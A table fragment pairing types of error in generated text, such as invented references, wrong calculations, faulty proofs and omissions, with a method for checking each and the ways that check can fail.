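| Contradiction within the text | A checker with instructions to compare specific passages | It misses a pair of passages, or cannot tell which one is right |
| Wrong calculation | Running the calculation in code | The formula or the input figures are wrong |
| Faulty program | Running tests | No test covers the fault, or a bad test rejects correct code |
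| Faulty mathematical proof | A proof checker, with a person reading the formal statement | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| False fact | Lookup in a trusted source | The source is outdated or irrelevant, or the checker misreads it |
| Invented or altered reference | A database comparison, then a model with lookup for unsettled cases | The databases lack a genuine paper, or the real paper doesn't support the claim |
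| Claim that its source doesn't support | Reading the full source | The checker misinterprets the source, or the source itself is wrong |
| Misread image | A fresh observation with the proposed answer hidden | The model misreads the image again |
| Omission | A list of required items, with a separate check for each | The list is incomplete |
| Ambiguous claim | A separate check of each meaning | Nobody listed the intended meaning |
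| Error that the checker passes with confidence | A random human audit of passed claims | The error is too rare to appear in the sample, or the auditor misses it |
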